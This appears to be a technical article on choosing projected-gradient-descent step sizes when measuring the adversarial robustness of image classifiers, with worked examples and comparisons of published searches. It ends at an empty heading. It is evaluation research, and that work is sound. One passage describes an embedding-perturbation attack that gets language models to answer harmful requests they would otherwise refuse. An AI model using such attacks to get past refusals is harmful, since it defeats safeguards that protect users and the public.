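# Choosing attack step sizes on one model: how far the choice carries over, and how to compare attacks and defences fairly

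## What the step size does and what adversarial accuracy measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Changes that no person would notice can switch the label of a cat photograph from "cat" to "truck". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces demonstrations on spam filters back to 2004 and credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to produce such inputs for neural networks by following gradients.

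Researchers test a model's resistance to attack by attacking it and measuring its adversarial accuracy (many papers call it robust accuracy), which is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Adversarial accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the model. Most common attacks change the input in a series of small steps. Evaluators often try several step sizes on one model, pick the one that gives the lowest accuracy, and reuse it on other models. Whether they can safely do this depends on how the step size affects the attack and on what adversarial accuracy measures.

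Without a limit, an attack could replace an image with one from a different class. Evaluators therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make in a stated norm. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) of a change is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attack shift every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets the budget at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three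 times the L2 budget. A step size is a distance in one of these norms, so a value that suits L∞ attacks is no guide to the right value for L2 attacks.

The attacks discussed here are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters and can therefore compute gradients. Few real attackers know that much, but NIST says the purpose of assuming they do is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

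### The PGD update

An attack needs a measure of how wrong the model is. It uses the loss, L, the same quantity that training drives down: low when the model gives the correct label a high probability, high when it does not. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of each entry shows whether raising that pixel would raise the loss or lower it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size ε along those signs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for PGD as the standard test. The update is

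xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and α the step size. Π is the projection. In the L∞ case it takes any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original and puts it back at the nearest allowed value, and it does the same for values outside the range from 0 to 1. The attack repeats this K times. (The name says "descent" although the attack climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

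The update keeps only the sign of the gradient, so α alone sets how far a pixel moves, however steep the gradient is. Mądry and colleagues say they use signs because this makes the step size simpler to choose. L2 attacks usually do the equivalent by scaling the whole gradient to length one and then multiplying by α.

Suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 100 out of 255, and the attack has a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The pixel can then range from 92 to 108. The attack starts from a random point in that range, here 105.

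| Step | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 107 | + | 109 | 108 |
| 3 | 108 | − | 106 | 106 |

The second step takes the pixel past the limit, and the projection returns it to 108. At the third step the sign has flipped, which can happen because the other pixels have moved too, so the pixel moves back inwards.

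The loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region, and a single run climbs only one, so evaluators restart the attack from several random points. They count an input as broken if any run makes the model misclassify it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy against one run of 100 steps and 89.3% against 20 such runs.

A step size can also be too small. If the pixel had started at 100 and moved upwards every time, three steps would have brought it to 106, short of the limit. In general, K steps of size α cover at most K·α, and if that is less than ε, an attack that starts at the original input cannot use its full budget. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, had this problem. Its PGD attack was weaker than one-step FGSM, which reviewers found odd. The authors then varied the step size from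 0.005 to 0.10 with the number of steps fixed at ten. PGD grew stronger with every increase and overtook FGSM from 0.05 upwards. They attributed the effect to how they had normalised their tabular data, but ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.1, a third of a budget of 0.3, whatever the data are. Their remedy, α = ε/K, is the smallest step size that can reach the limit, so a pixel that moves back at any step will fall short.

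Steps can also be too large. If α is 2ε or more, every step moves each pixel to one end of its allowed range or the other. The attack weakens well before that point. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, scores an attack by the percentage by which it lowers a detector's AUROC, a measure of how well the detector separates real images from generated ones. With ten steps and a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a step size of 0.01 lowered AUROC by 64.8%, 0.03 by 57.6% and 0.05 by only 40.1%. At double the budget, 0.03 was the best of the three. The attack was computed on some detectors and scored on another, so the figures partly reflect how well the altered images carried over.

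### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Evaluators want to know a model's true adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that under these norms the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

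The count can err in one direction only. When the attack breaks an input, the altered input is there to inspect, and it proves that the model is vulnerable at that point. When the attack fails, a better attack might still have succeeded. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024), in *HO-FMN*, liken this to looking for bugs in software, where finding none does not show that there are none. Write R for true adversarial accuracy and A(α) for what PGD measures with step size α. Then on the same test inputs

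A(α) ≥ R for every α.

A poor step size leaves some breakable inputs unbroken, which raises A(α) without changing R and makes the model look more robust than it is. An attack could understate robustness only through a mistake, such as leaving out the projection and exceeding the budget. Evaluators who try several step sizes therefore keep the lowest accuracy instead of averaging, because the lowest value is closest to R and the higher ones are not evidence that the model is more robust.

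Ordinary test accuracy is a sample estimate that is too high as often as too low, and testing on more images makes it more accurate. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that adversarial accuracy is biased, and testing on more images does not correct for a weak attack. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack achieves. Nobody can compute obscurity directly, and a high adversarial accuracy may come from a strong defence or a weak attack. For example, the PixelDefend defence scored 75% on CIFAR-10 in its original evaluation but below 10% under their attacks.

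Stronger attacks gradually lower the measured accuracy even of a model that has held up. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Under FGSM with ε = 8/255 its accuracy was 56.1%, under seven PGD steps of 2/255 it was 50.0%, and under twenty such steps it was 45.8%. Three years later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a published network from the same work with a set of attacks that includes a PGD variant which adjusts its own step size. They measured 44.04%, compared with an earlier figure of 47.04% for the same, unchanged network. This three-point difference is small, but it can be enough to separate neighbours on a leaderboard.

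Certification methods give a lower bound on R by proving that no change within the budget can flip a given prediction. Croce and colleagues leave these bounds out of their benchmark because they are often far too low, especially for models not trained for certification.

Attacks can also fail because of the model. In gradient masking, the model's gradients are uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The gradients may be zero, random or numerically broken, or they may point in a useless direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially.

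Gradient masking and a bad step size are easy to mistake for each other. Athalye and colleagues list a one-step attack beating an iterative one as a warning sign of masking. The cybersecurity classifiers showed this sign, but a larger step size alone removed it. An evaluator who sees it should vary α before concluding anything about the model's gradients.

### Adversarial training and the two optimisers

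Adversarial training is the defence behind most of the models that matter here. In place of the original training images, the model learns from images that an attack has altered against its current weights, together with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over the training data, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

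The inner part looks for the change δ that increases the model's loss most, which is the attacker's task. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. For CIFAR-10, they solved the inner part with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 and the outer part with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for training networks.

On a model without adversarial training, the details of the attack hardly matter. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which each input first failed during a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.1. For a model trained on clean data, most failures came at the first update. For a model adversarially trained at the same budget, they were spread across the run, and for one trained at a budget of 0.2, many inputs had still not failed by the end. When nearly every input fails immediately, most step sizes will look equally good. Differences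 between them show up on models that resist the attack, so it makes sense to tune an attack on an adversarially trained model.

Since adversarial training contains an attack, the word "optimiser" has two meanings in this literature. The attack optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the input. Sign steps are one such rule. Uesato and colleagues instead used Adam, which is better known from training and scales each step using a running record of past gradients. Mura and colleagues treat the attack optimiser as a setting to choose, along with the loss and the schedule for shrinking the step size, but Athalye and colleagues held that this choice matters far less than using an iterative attack in the first place. The training optimiser is the rule, with its learning rate, that produced the model's weights. Training ends before the evaluation begins, so the training optimiser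 can affect the result only through the trained model.

"Step size" is also ambiguous, since some papers, including Mądry and colleagues', use it for the learning rate as well. Here α always means the attack's step size.

### What can overfit to what

An attack tuned on one model may do badly on another, which is naturally called overfitting. Two other problems are also called overfitting or raise the same worry.

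Poor results with copied adversarial images are little evidence of whether a borrowed step size α will work. An attacker without access to a model can alter images against a substitute, and these often fool the target too. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0% when computed on the network itself. Accuracy was 64.2% with images altered against an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below the figure with no attack, with images altered against a copy trained only on natural images. That experiment transferred finished images between models. An evaluator who borrows a step size transfers only that number, and the attack computes fresh gradients on the new target.

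A defence can also overfit to an attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against FGSM with a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore warns against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. Standard attack settings carry a related risk, because defences developed and selected against one fixed α may resist that α in particular.

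A borrowed step size is an attack setting fitted to another model. Carlini and colleagues reject default settings because people have adapted existing attacks and their parameters to existing defences, so there is a good chance that these attacks will work poorly on a new defence. Croce and colleagues suspect that some attacks already overfit to two adversarially trained models that nearly everyone tests on.

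Direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the attacker disturbs an agent that acts in an environment. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences against 432 configurations of one learned attack. The strongest 5% of configurations, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences. The configurations control how an attacking network learns, which is more delicate than the length of a PGD step, so the result makes the concern plausible for image classifiers but doesn't show how large it is.

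*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same habit in work on model inversion, where an attacker tries to reconstruct a model's training data. Defences that alter the gradients used by these attacks were tested with fixed attacks and fixed settings, so some of their apparent privacy came from the evaluation. Mura and colleagues repeat their search for the best attack settings on every model they test, because those settings may change from one model to the next. On 12 robust models, their attack found smaller successful perturbations than its competitors, but it could also vary the loss and the attack optimiser, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the step size.

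## How to search for a step size on one model

Evaluators have to search for a step size because steps that are too short and steps that are too long both weaken the attack. With most other settings, they can safely err in one direction. More steps and more restarts, for example, rarely weaken an attack, so Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators who are in doubt to pick the stronger value.

Before the search, the evaluator fixes the perturbation budget ε, the loss and the attack optimiser. The budget is part of the claim being tested, such as "this model resists L∞ changes of 8/255", so raising it would strengthen the attack but test a different claim. The loss and optimiser determine what a step of a given size does. The choice of step size also depends on the norm. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared PGD step sizes on MNIST and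 CIFAR-10 models and chose ε/10 for L∞ attacks, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes.

The evaluator then chooses a grid of step sizes, each a fixed multiple of the one before. For ε = 8/255, doubling from 0.25/255 to 8/255 gives six values, from 1/32 of the budget to all of it. Six evenly spaced values over the same range would put four above 3/255 and only two below it.

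An evaluator has to test each step size with several numbers of steps, K, and several restarts. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps an attack needs is generally inversely proportional to the step size and proportional to the budget. A search that keeps K low therefore favours large steps. Trying several values of K need not take much compute. With a constant step size, the first 20 steps of a 60-step run are the same as a 20-step run from the same starting point. An evaluator who records the step at which each input first fails can therefore calculate the accuracy for every smaller K from one long run.

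This first pass can use a random sample of the test inputs and skip any that the model gets wrong without an attack, since those already count as errors. Every step size should get the same inputs and the same starting points, so that luck affects them all alike. A sample is enough to discard poor step sizes but not to rank good ones, because a difference of 0.3 percentage points is 30 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images but only about three in a sample of 1,000. It is therefore safer to carry forward the best two or three step sizes than only the best one.

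If the best step size is the smallest or the largest on the grid, the evaluator adds values beyond it and runs the search again. In the sweeps described earlier, the largest step size did best on the cybersecurity classifiers, and the smallest did best at the lower of RAID's two budgets. In both cases, a value outside the grid might have done better.

Finally, the evaluator reruns the best settings on all the test inputs and checks that doubling K does not lower the accuracy further. Carlini and colleagues recommend this doubling test and report that at least ten random starting points have worked well in earlier studies. They also ask evaluators to publish every setting and how they chose it. The evaluator repeats the search for each new ε.

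Some published evaluations don't report such a search. Mądry and colleagues chose 20 steps of 2/255 for their hardest CIFAR-10 attack because other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly, but they do not list the settings they tried. *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, from August 2026, adopts α = ε/4 as common practice, with 20 steps. It uses one random start per image because it follows a single attack path for each. Its evidence that 20 steps were enough is that the loss levelled off before the last step. This checks K only for α = ε/4, and an attack with another α might level off at a higher loss.

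### Where to centre the grid

One of two common first guesses for the step size is α = 2.5ε/K, which lets the attack travel 2.5ε in total over K steps. The two ends of a pixel's allowed range are 2ε apart, so the attack can get from any starting point to any other allowed point with 0.5ε to spare. People usually associate the rule with Mądry and colleagues, but the 2017 text of their paper does not state it, and their settings depart from it. With ε = 8/255, they used steps of 2/255 in both their 7-step and 20-step attacks, where the formula gives 2.9/255 and 1/255.

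The other formula is α = ε/√K. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used it for several attacks in ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests image classifiers against kinds of attack they did not meet in training. They state it alongside their training attacks, most of which took 10 steps, while their evaluation attacks took 200. For attacks that adjust simulated fog or snow, they used √(0.001/K) instead, because the range of those adjustments does not depend on ε. (The 2023 version of the benchmark used sweeps over step sizes.)

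Kang and colleagues justify these choices by a classical result on convex functions that may have sharp corners, for which such step sizes give the best guaranteed rate of progress. An attack climbs, so the matching case is a concave loss, which has the shape of a single hill. Suppose that its gradient is never longer than G, and that the attack starts at the original input and takes K steps of length α along the gradient, with an L2 budget of ε. The highest loss it finds then falls short of the highest loss in the allowed region by at most

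G · ( ε²/(2Kα) + α/2 )

The first term comes from the distance the attack has to cover and shrinks as the step size increases, while the second comes from overshooting and grows. Their sum is smallest where the two terms are equal, at α = ε/√K. This guarantee does not carry over to PGD on a neural network, because the network's loss has many peaks and sign steps do not follow the gradient exactly.

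*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reaches the same formula by a different argument. Its experiments needed attacks that used the full budget, but with some standard step sizes the attacks stopped well short of it. The paper therefore treats the attack as a random walk. A walk of K steps in unrelated directions, each of L2 length α, typically ends about α√K from its start, and setting that distance equal to ε gives α = ε/√K. Assuming unrelated directions is cautious, because an attack whose steps mostly point the same way travels further.

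For ε = 8/255 and K = 20, the formulas give

2.5ε/K = 1/255 ≈ 0.0039

ε/√K ≈ 1.79/255 ≈ 0.0070

The two formulas give the same step size at about six steps, and the difference grows as the number of steps increases. At 100 steps, the square-root formula gives a step four times as long as the other. A grid that doubles from 0.5/255 to 4/255 spans both values for K = 20 and includes smaller and larger ones.

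### A worked case from 2019

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, published an unusually full record of a search. They had adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the help of 500,000 extra unlabelled images, and they tuned a PGD attack to lower that model's accuracy as far as possible. The budget was 8/255, or about 0.031 on their scale from 0 to 1. They tried three step sizes with three numbers of steps, using five restarts each time, and counted an image as broken if the model misclassified it at any step of any restart. The model's accuracy, in per cent, was:

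| Number of steps | α = 0.005 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| 40 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| 60 | 62.6 | 62.5 | 62.8 |

The middle step size, α = 0.01, was the strongest at every step count, though it tied with 0.02 at 20 steps. They chose 0.01 with 40 steps because 60 steps brought almost no gain. The smallest step size, 0.005, improved most with extra steps and had nearly caught up by 60. If they had tested only 20 steps, 0.005 would have looked clearly worse, and the tie with 0.02, the largest size tested, would have been a reason to try 0.04.

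The differences are small, and some are noise. Carmon and colleagues saw variation of about 0.05 points when they repeated the same attack on the same model. In the column for 0.02, accuracy rises from 62.9 to 63.0 between 20 and 40 steps. Because they counted a success at any step, a longer run from the same starting points cannot raise accuracy, so the rise must come from different random starts, along with rounding. A gap of 0.1 points between two cells is therefore no reason to prefer one setting. The half-point gap between 0.01 and 0.02 at 40 steps is much larger than this noise.

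The paper's table and caption show 0.01 as the most effective step size, so where the text describes 0.01 as "worse for our model" than 0.007, it must mean that 0.01 did more damage, not that it was the weaker attack. The grid does not include 0.007, which comes from an earlier attack in the style of Mądry and colleagues. That attack used 20 steps and a single restart, and left the model at 63.1%. The paper's own attack left it at 62.5%, but it also had twice the steps and five times the restarts, so the published figures do not isolate the effect of moving from 0.007 to 0.01.

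They then held the step size at 0.01 and the number of steps at 40, and varied the restarts. Accuracy was 62.7% with two restarts, 62.5% with four and 62.3% with twenty, so on this model restarts beyond the first few mattered about as little as the step size did. Restarts can matter more on other models. For a model trained by Hendrycks and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues list 57.4% as the lowest accuracy under the ordinary attacks, and cite an attack with 1,000 restarts that reduced accuracy to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

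Results on the same model hint that borrowed settings may be unreliable. The attack tuned by Carmon and colleagues left the model with 57.7% accuracy, while the older attack left it with 57.4% despite using fewer steps and restarts. This small gap could come from differences in code. On TRADES, another published model, the tuned attack was the strongest, leaving 55.4% accuracy compared with 55.8% for the older attack.

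For other budgets, Carmon and colleagues searched again, with 40 steps and five restarts throughout:

| Budget ε | Step sizes tried |
|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 |
| 0.016 | 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 |
| 0.024 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |
| 0.039 | 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |

They expected smaller budgets to need smaller steps and chose their grids accordingly. The smallest step size in each grid is between about an eighth and a fifth of the budget ε, and the largest is between a half and five sixths.

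The starting formulas would have been poor substitutes for this search. The table below compares them with the best step size from Carmon and colleagues (20, 40 and 60 steps) and from the L∞ comparison in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (150 steps), all as multiples of ε.

| Number of steps | 2.5ε/K | ε/√K | Best in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.32 and 0.64 (tied) |
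| 40 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 150 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

In every row the best step is longer than either formula gives, and the square-root formula comes closer. The 150-step comparison used steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75, with the best of ten random starts kept for each. ε/10 did best on average across its models. The formula 2.5ε/K gives ε/60, which lies between the two shortest steps in that grid, and both did worse on average. Two searches on a few small-image models cannot establish a better formula, but they show that a narrow grid around 2.5ε/K could miss the best value by a factor of five.

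A search of this kind can take only a few hours. Carmon and colleagues needed 30 minutes on four graphics processors for one run of their final attack, which computes up to 200 gradients per image. Their nine-cell grid needs 1,800 gradients per image, which would take about four and a half hours at the same rate. Taking the results for the shorter runs from intermediate steps of the 60-step runs would have halved that time.

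### Why keeping the lowest accuracy is valid

In most of machine learning, trying many settings on the test data and reporting the best result is a mistake, because the best score is partly luck. Attacks on a fixed, deterministic model are different. If the model misclassifies an altered input once, it will do so every time, whichever setting produced the input and however many settings failed first. This is true even if the attack succeeded because of a lucky starting point, so luck in the search cannot push the lowest accuracy in the grid below the model's true adversarial accuracy on those inputs.

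Because successes are permanent, the evaluator can also combine them across step sizes. Write s(x, α) = 1 if the model still classifies input x correctly after the attack with step size α, and 0 if it does not. The adversarial accuracy A(α) is the average of s(x, α) over the inputs. The combined accuracy, U, counts an input as correct only if it survives every step size:

U = average over x of [ min over α of s(x, α) ]

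With R as the true adversarial accuracy on the same inputs,

R ≤ U ≤ min over α of A(α)

The second inequality holds because an input that survives every step size also survives the best single one. The following example uses invented results for eight inputs to show how the two figures can differ.

| Input (invented data) | α = 1/255 | α = 2/255 | α = 4/255 | Any step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
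| 1 | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| 3 | correct | broken | broken | broken |
| 4 | correct | broken | correct | broken |
| 5 | broken | correct | correct | broken |
| 6 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 7 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 8 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

The best single step size leaves the model at 50% accuracy. Input 5 survives that attack but fails against the shorter step, so only three of the eight inputs survive every attack, and true adversarial accuracy on these inputs is at most 37.5%.

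The gap is much wider here than it is likely to be in practice. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same input-by-input count across different attacks, and they observe that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. Even so, the combined figure takes little extra compute, because the evaluator can run the best step size on all inputs and then try the others only on the inputs that survive. An input that has already failed counts as a failure whatever the other step sizes do. The combined figure comes from a larger attack than any single step size, so the evaluator has to use the same set of step sizes on every other model in the comparison.

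### Randomised defences

The argument fails for a model that behaves randomly, such as one that adds fresh noise to every image before classifying it. Such a model may misclassify an altered image once and classify it correctly the next time. A single error then shows only that the model can misclassify that image, and a search over many settings will accumulate such errors.

Suppose an altered image fools the model 5% of the time. An attacker who submits it once will usually fail. A search with nine settings and five restarts makes 45 attempts, and if each has an independent 5% chance, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Counting the image as broken if any attempt succeeded would therefore make the model look far weaker than it is. Checking for success at every step would exaggerate the weakness further, because it adds many more random draws. Keeping the lowest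 accuracy across settings has the same problem to a lesser degree, since the setting that produced it may have had favourable noise.

The remedy is to separate the search from the measurement. The evaluator chooses the step size in one set of runs and saves the altered images that this step size produces. The model then classifies those images many times with fresh randomness, and the evaluator reports the average accuracy over these new runs.

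Randomness can also weaken the attack, since each gradient reflects only one draw of the noise. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to calculate each step's gradient over several draws, so that the altered image works against the defence in general. They also suggest testing the attack with the randomness fixed to a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty, and tuning the step size against the full defence would be premature.

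### When tuning needs separate inputs

An evaluator can tune an attack and report its results on the same inputs if the model is deterministic and the claim is only an upper bound on that model's adversarial accuracy. But recommending a setting, or claiming that one attack is better than another, requires inputs that weren't used to choose the settings. A claim like "A step size of 0.01 lowers this model's accuracy to 62.5%" is a prediction about new images, and the best of many settings will usually look a little stronger on the images used to select it than on others.

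Separate inputs are also necessary when the attack itself learns from data. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, attacked three language models through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a prompt's words inside the model. A small change to these numbers can lead a model to answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Computing gradients is the slow part of such an attack, so the researchers trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal state. Such a formula may work unusually well on the prompts it was fitted to, so they selected all their settings on data separate from the test prompts. For the main experiments, the test prompts came from a 320-prompt set.

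Their tuning had three stages, and each stage kept the winners of the one before:

1. They tuned the gradient predictor at a fixed budget of 0.005, trying different layers of the model and different ways of generating training examples.
2. They tried eight budgets for each norm and kept the best.
3. They tuned the settings specific to each attack. For PGD with N = 5 steps, the candidates for the step size were ε/N, 2ε/N, 0.001 and 0.002. They made this choice separately for ordinary PGD and for the version with predicted gradients.

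Searching in stages takes 168 trials, whereas trying all 156 distinct first-stage combinations with eight budgets and four step sizes would take 4,992. However, a staged search can miss a combination whose parts do well only together, such as a larger budget that needs a longer step. At a budget of 0.005, the four candidate step sizes also include only two distinct values, 0.001 (ε/N) and 0.002 (2ε/N).

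Two features of this procedure would not suit a robustness evaluation. First, Ciosek and colleagues tuned the budget, which is reasonable when studying how quickly an attack can produce successes but not when testing a model against a stated budget. Second, they ranked settings by successful attacks per second. On Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models, one-step FGSM with exact gradients succeeded on 12.6% of prompts and produced 0.65 successes per second, while ten-step PGD succeeded on 35.6% but produced only 0.18 per second. FGSM therefore ranks higher, although PGD exposes nearly three times as many failures. This conflict largely disappears when only the step size is tuned. With the number of steps fixed at five, every step size takes about the same time, so the one that produces the most successes per second also has the highest success rate.

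Success is also harder to verify here than in image classification, because another program has to judge whether the model's reply is harmful. If that judge sometimes makes mistakes, a search over many settings will favour those that benefit from them. Testing the chosen setting on new prompts removes any advantage it gained from mistakes on particular tuning prompts, but it does not correct a judge that consistently mistakes a certain kind of harmless reply for a harmful one.

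## Why the best step size differs between models

Models differ in where their errors lie within the allowed region and in how the loss changes on the way there, so a step size too short to reach one model's errors can jump over another's.

### Two models that need opposite step sizes

This example uses two invented models and an image with a single pixel. All distances are in units of 1/255. The budget is 8, and the attack takes five sign steps from the original value, 0. It succeeds if any step lands on a value that the model misclassifies.

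Model A makes errors only for changes of 7.5 or more, and its loss rises steadily up to that point. Model B makes errors only for changes between 4.5 and 5.5, and its loss rises until 5, then falls.

| Step size | Path on A | Result on A | Path on B | Result on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | correct | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | broken |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 8 | broken | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | correct |
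| 4 | 4, 8, 8, 8, 8 | broken | 4, 8, 4, 8, 4 | correct |
| 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | broken | 8, 0, 8, 0, 8 | correct |

With a step size of 4, the attack reaches the limit on A in two steps. On B it passes over the narrow band of errors. At a perturbation of 4 the loss is still rising, so the attack moves to 8, and at 8 the loss is falling, so it moves back to 4. An evaluator who tunes on A would discard the step size of 1, the only one in the table that breaks B. Model B would then look robust although an error lies well within the budget.

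Extra steps fix only one of these failures. Eight steps of 1 would break A, but on B the attack with steps of 4 would alternate between 4 and 8 forever. Doubling K is therefore a good way to detect steps that are too short, but not steps that are too long.

A step size of 1.6, which is ε/K, breaks both models. With it, the attack reaches 8 on A at the fifth step and 4.8 on B at the third. However, a search on A would not favour 1.6 over 4, since both succeed there.

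Random starts help too. With steps of 4, about a quarter of random starting points lead into B's band of errors, so five restarts would reach the band roughly three times in four.

These calculations use invented models. A real image has thousands of pixel values, and the gradient for each depends on the others. Still, two measurements on real networks are consistent with an attack that bounces. Croce and Hein found that the loss under fixed-step PGD levels off after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and that such small steps gave no better results. *WITCHcraft* (2019) describes an attack with random step sizes, which would break the cycle between 4 and 8. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, its advantage over fixed steps was clearest when the steps were large.

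### How curvature limits a step

The example can be made more general. Suppose that the loss rises at a rate s where the attack stands, and that this slope falls by b for each unit of distance. A step of length α then raises the loss by approximately

αs − ½bα²

The gain is largest at α = s/b, and a step longer than 2s/b lowers the loss. For a sign step in many dimensions, s is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and b is how fast the slope falls along the step.

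On model A the slope never changes, so b is 0 and no step within the budget is too long. If model B's loss is −½(x − 5)², where x is the change to the pixel, then b is 1 everywhere. The best step on model B is 5 at the start but only 1 once x reaches 4, so no fixed α suits both positions.

The formula covers a loss that bends downwards. If the loss bends upwards, b is negative and longer steps gain even more. High curvature can still cause problems even then, because it may turn the gradient as the input moves, and a long step then continues in a direction where the gradient no longer points.

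Curvature also affects how far the attack has to go. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, derived a bound from the same kind of approximation. Let c be the rise in loss that it takes to cause an error, ‖g‖ the length of the gradient, and ν the strongest upward curvature in any direction. The nearest error is then at an L2 distance of at least

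(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

When c and ‖g‖ are both 1, this distance approaches 1 as the curvature approaches 0, and it is 0.5 when the curvature is 4. Errors are therefore farther from the input on a flatter model with the same c and gradient, so the attack has to move the input farther.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training reduces the curvature of the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18, a standard image network, that had been trained normally on CIFAR-10, and trained it further on adversarial images for 20 passes through the data. The curvature of the loss, measured in all 3,072 input dimensions and averaged over 100 test images, fell sharply.

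They also attacked both versions with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Network | FGSM (one step) | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After adversarial training | 61.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

Before the extra training, a single step across the whole budget missed many errors that 20 shorter steps found. Afterwards, the gap between the two attacks fell from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1. This is good evidence that long steps do less harm on a flatter model, although the experiment changed the number of steps along with their length and did not search over α.

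A model can be flat over one budget but not over a larger one. With a budget of 8/255, twenty short steps lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network about ten points further than one long step did. Models trained only on single-step attacks are a known exception. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that this training can create sharp bends in the loss near the data, which make one-step attacks fail.

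An adversarially trained tuning model may therefore resemble model A, where long steps do little harm. If so, a search on it would tend to choose steps that are too long for a defence with a more curved loss. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments compared the best α before and after flattening.

Two adversarially trained models can also differ a good deal from each other. The two in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* had the same architecture and training optimiser but were trained with different budgets, 0.1 and 0.2. The study attacked both with PGD, using a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.025, and measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. This is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the new gradient is at right angles to the old one. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, corresponding to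 turns of roughly 41 and 79 degrees.

The network whose gradient turned more was more robust. At a budget of 0.2 it kept 68.24% accuracy, compared with 8.35% for the other, so unstable gradients do not indicate a weak model. They may mean that steps of 0.025 were too long for that network near the start of the attack, but this can't be confirmed from the study because it used only one ratio of step size to budget.

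### Confident models
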